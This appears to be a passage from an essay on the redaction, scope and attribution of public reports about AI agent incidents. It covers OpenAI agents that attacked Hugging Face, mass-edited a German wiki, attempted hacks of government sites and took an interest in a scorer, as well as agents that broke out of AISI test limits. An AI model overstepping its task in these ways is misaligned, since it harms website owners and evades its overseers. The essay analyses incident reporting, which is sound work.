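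The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This lets readers treat an unmarked gap as something the investigators didn't find or didn't study. Hugging Face's first notice had no such statement, so readers couldn't tell whether the company lacked an exact date for the attack or had chosen not to give one.

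The statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, but other readers may need different details. OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could answer their questions without publishing that context, but an engineer at another developer who wants to know whether her training methods will produce similar agents might need it more than anything else in the report. A better statement would also name the kinds of reader who might need the missing details.

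### Objections to the scope

Critics of the investigation mostly objected to what its agreed scope left out. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July onward. The seven questions the investigators had to answer did not include how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

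The investigators also couldn't run the prototype model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Some critics argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, since OpenAI controlled the access, the dates and the redactions, and could choose not to invite anyone next time.

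Wijk and colleagues had acknowledged most of these limits in the report. They wrote that their AI analysts made errors, tended to describe the agents too charitably, and might have deceived the investigators. They also admitted making some judgment calls knowing that a harsh process could discourage companies from inviting investigators. They still stood by their conclusions. When a critic wanted an earlier starting point, they replied that root causes were outside the scope. They credited OpenAI for inviting them back twice and providing far more data than it had planned to.

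The critics are right that the most important loss came from excluding the question of how training had produced the behavior. Cutting 100 quotations to 30 probably deprived engineers of much less useful information. The published list of excluded questions reveals this kind of loss, which a redaction statement can't do because investigators have nothing to redact on a subject they never studied. That makes the list at least as valuable as the redaction statement.

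This doesn't mean the investigators should have refused the terms. OpenAI's August report described the earlier and later events, and without the outside investigators the public would have had less evidence about the motive. But the investigators' report is not a check on OpenAI's account as a whole, because they hadn't seen that account before publication and weren't asked to confirm it.

Redactions would do more damage if the evidence for a conclusion were a trade secret. Suppose investigators used a developer's internal data to estimate how quickly its models were improving, and the developer removed most of the supporting evidence because it could help competitors. A regulator who trusted the investigators could still use the estimate, but a researcher couldn't check it. Paraphrasing the evidence would probably not help, because a paraphrase detailed enough to support the estimate would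 also reveal the secret.

### Better investigated as well as fuller

The accounts of the Hugging Face attack became more useful over six weeks, partly because they were less sanitized and partly because the later writers knew more. The table separates these two causes as far as the public record allows.

| Detail | When it became public | Why earlier accounts lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | 21 July | Neither company knew until 20 July |
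| The exact dates | 27 July | Hugging Face had mentioned only a weekend, and may still have been checking |
| The name Artifactory | 28 July | OpenAI knew it, but the vendor was preparing a fix |
| The alerts before the attack | August | Some OpenAI staff knew, but perhaps not those who wrote the July posts |
| The agents' interest in the scorer | August | Nobody had studied enough transcripts |

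The name Artifactory is the only clear case of a company withholding a detail it knew. It was also among the most useful details for defenders, and OpenAI released it within a week. The change in the stated motive, which mattered most to engineers, came from better investigation. If OpenAI had published everything it understood on 21 July, readers would still have got the wrong explanation.

Publishing the raw transcripts that day might have let outsiders correct it sooner. But the analysis took expert investigators three visits and an enormous amount of computing, so few readers could have done it. The transcripts would also have exposed credentials and working attack methods.

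METR's private and published reports would make a much cleaner comparison. The same people wrote both from the same evidence, so the differences come mainly from OpenAI's redactions and edits. Independent engineers could each read one version and list the repairs they would recommend based on it. For now, the redaction statement is the only public assessment of how the two reports compare.

The accounts also give different start dates for the attack, though these don't conflict because they mark different steps. The relevant events start on 8 July in OpenAI's report and on 9 July in Forlini's timeline, while Wijk and colleagues date the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July. A regulator comparing how quickly companies detect attacks would need to use the same definition of an attack's start for all of them.

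### Tracing agents without a report from the developer

OpenAI mentioned on 28 July that its agents had also used a few accounts during other tests. Readers couldn't tell from this how widely the agents had operated. On 4 September Reuters reported that a swarm of them had taken over a German wiki for programmers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that they made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and that OpenAI acknowledged the episode.

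The research organization Transluce then looked for similar activity in public records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the scans kept by a service that checks web addresses for threats. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, which were using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. The agents had tried three times to hack a provider of public data, apparently without success. Their tasks were unrelated to hacking and seem to have been ordinary searches for statistics.

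Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to the agents on the German wiki through shared targets, tactics and timing. One target was an Australian government health website. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. This supports this way of linking incidents, though the two accounts may not describe exactly the same events.

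The three kinds of evidence aren't equally strong. Many developers test their agents on the same public questions, so agents from different companies could easily visit the same website. It would be a bigger coincidence if they also stopped on the same day, as the activity on the scanning service and the wiki did. Suppose eight developers are equally likely to be responsible, so the odds for each are 1 to 7. If matching targets are twice as likely when the agents have the same developer, the odds rise to 2 to 7, a probability of 22%. If a matching stop date is 50 times as likely, the odds rise further to 100 to 7, or 93%. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes the clues are independent.

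A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a log can reveal about an agent's task. It examines more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June through a Portuguese web archive. The year, states and type of bullying requested matched a question in a public test of web searching. More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of these fitted the same question.

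These researchers could probably have identified OpenAI as the source of a sanitized report. Even the description "an agent looking up school statistics overloaded a government website in June" could have led them to the archive. A report is much harder to keep anonymous when the agent has left records on other people's computers.

Readers could learn much less from the logs about the agents' reasons. One group of requests contained a series of odd values, and Cable and colleagues wrote that its purpose was unclear without the agents' reasoning text. They also declined to confidently attribute some failed attempts on Canada's national archives to OpenAI, although the tactics and period were similar. For the same reason, they were less sure about activity from November 2025 than about the more distinctive activity from March 2026 onward. Because they stated how confident they were and released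 data, other researchers could decide which findings to rely on.

This outside evidence may be enough for a website owner, who can see what the agents requested, when and through which service, and search her own logs for matching requests. An engineer at another AI developer learns that ordinary research tasks can lead to hacking attempts, but not which instruction, reward or obstacle led to them. Only OpenAI has the records that could show this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI was still investigating after the list of affected sites had grown to include a chemistry teacher's website, and it maintained that the Hugging Face attack was the most serious case.

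Outsiders also can't calculate how often agents misbehave, because they don't know how many ran without trouble, but an organization that runs the tests itself can. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on a separate incident in late July in which agents went beyond the limits of its cybersecurity tests. It named the models and gave the total number of runs, so a regulator can calculate that 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, went wrong.

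Even then, the count depends on what is treated as a separate failure. AISI found 19 cases in those 10 runs, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. If AISI had published only the totals for each model, readers could have assumed that Mythos 5 had failed 17 separate times.
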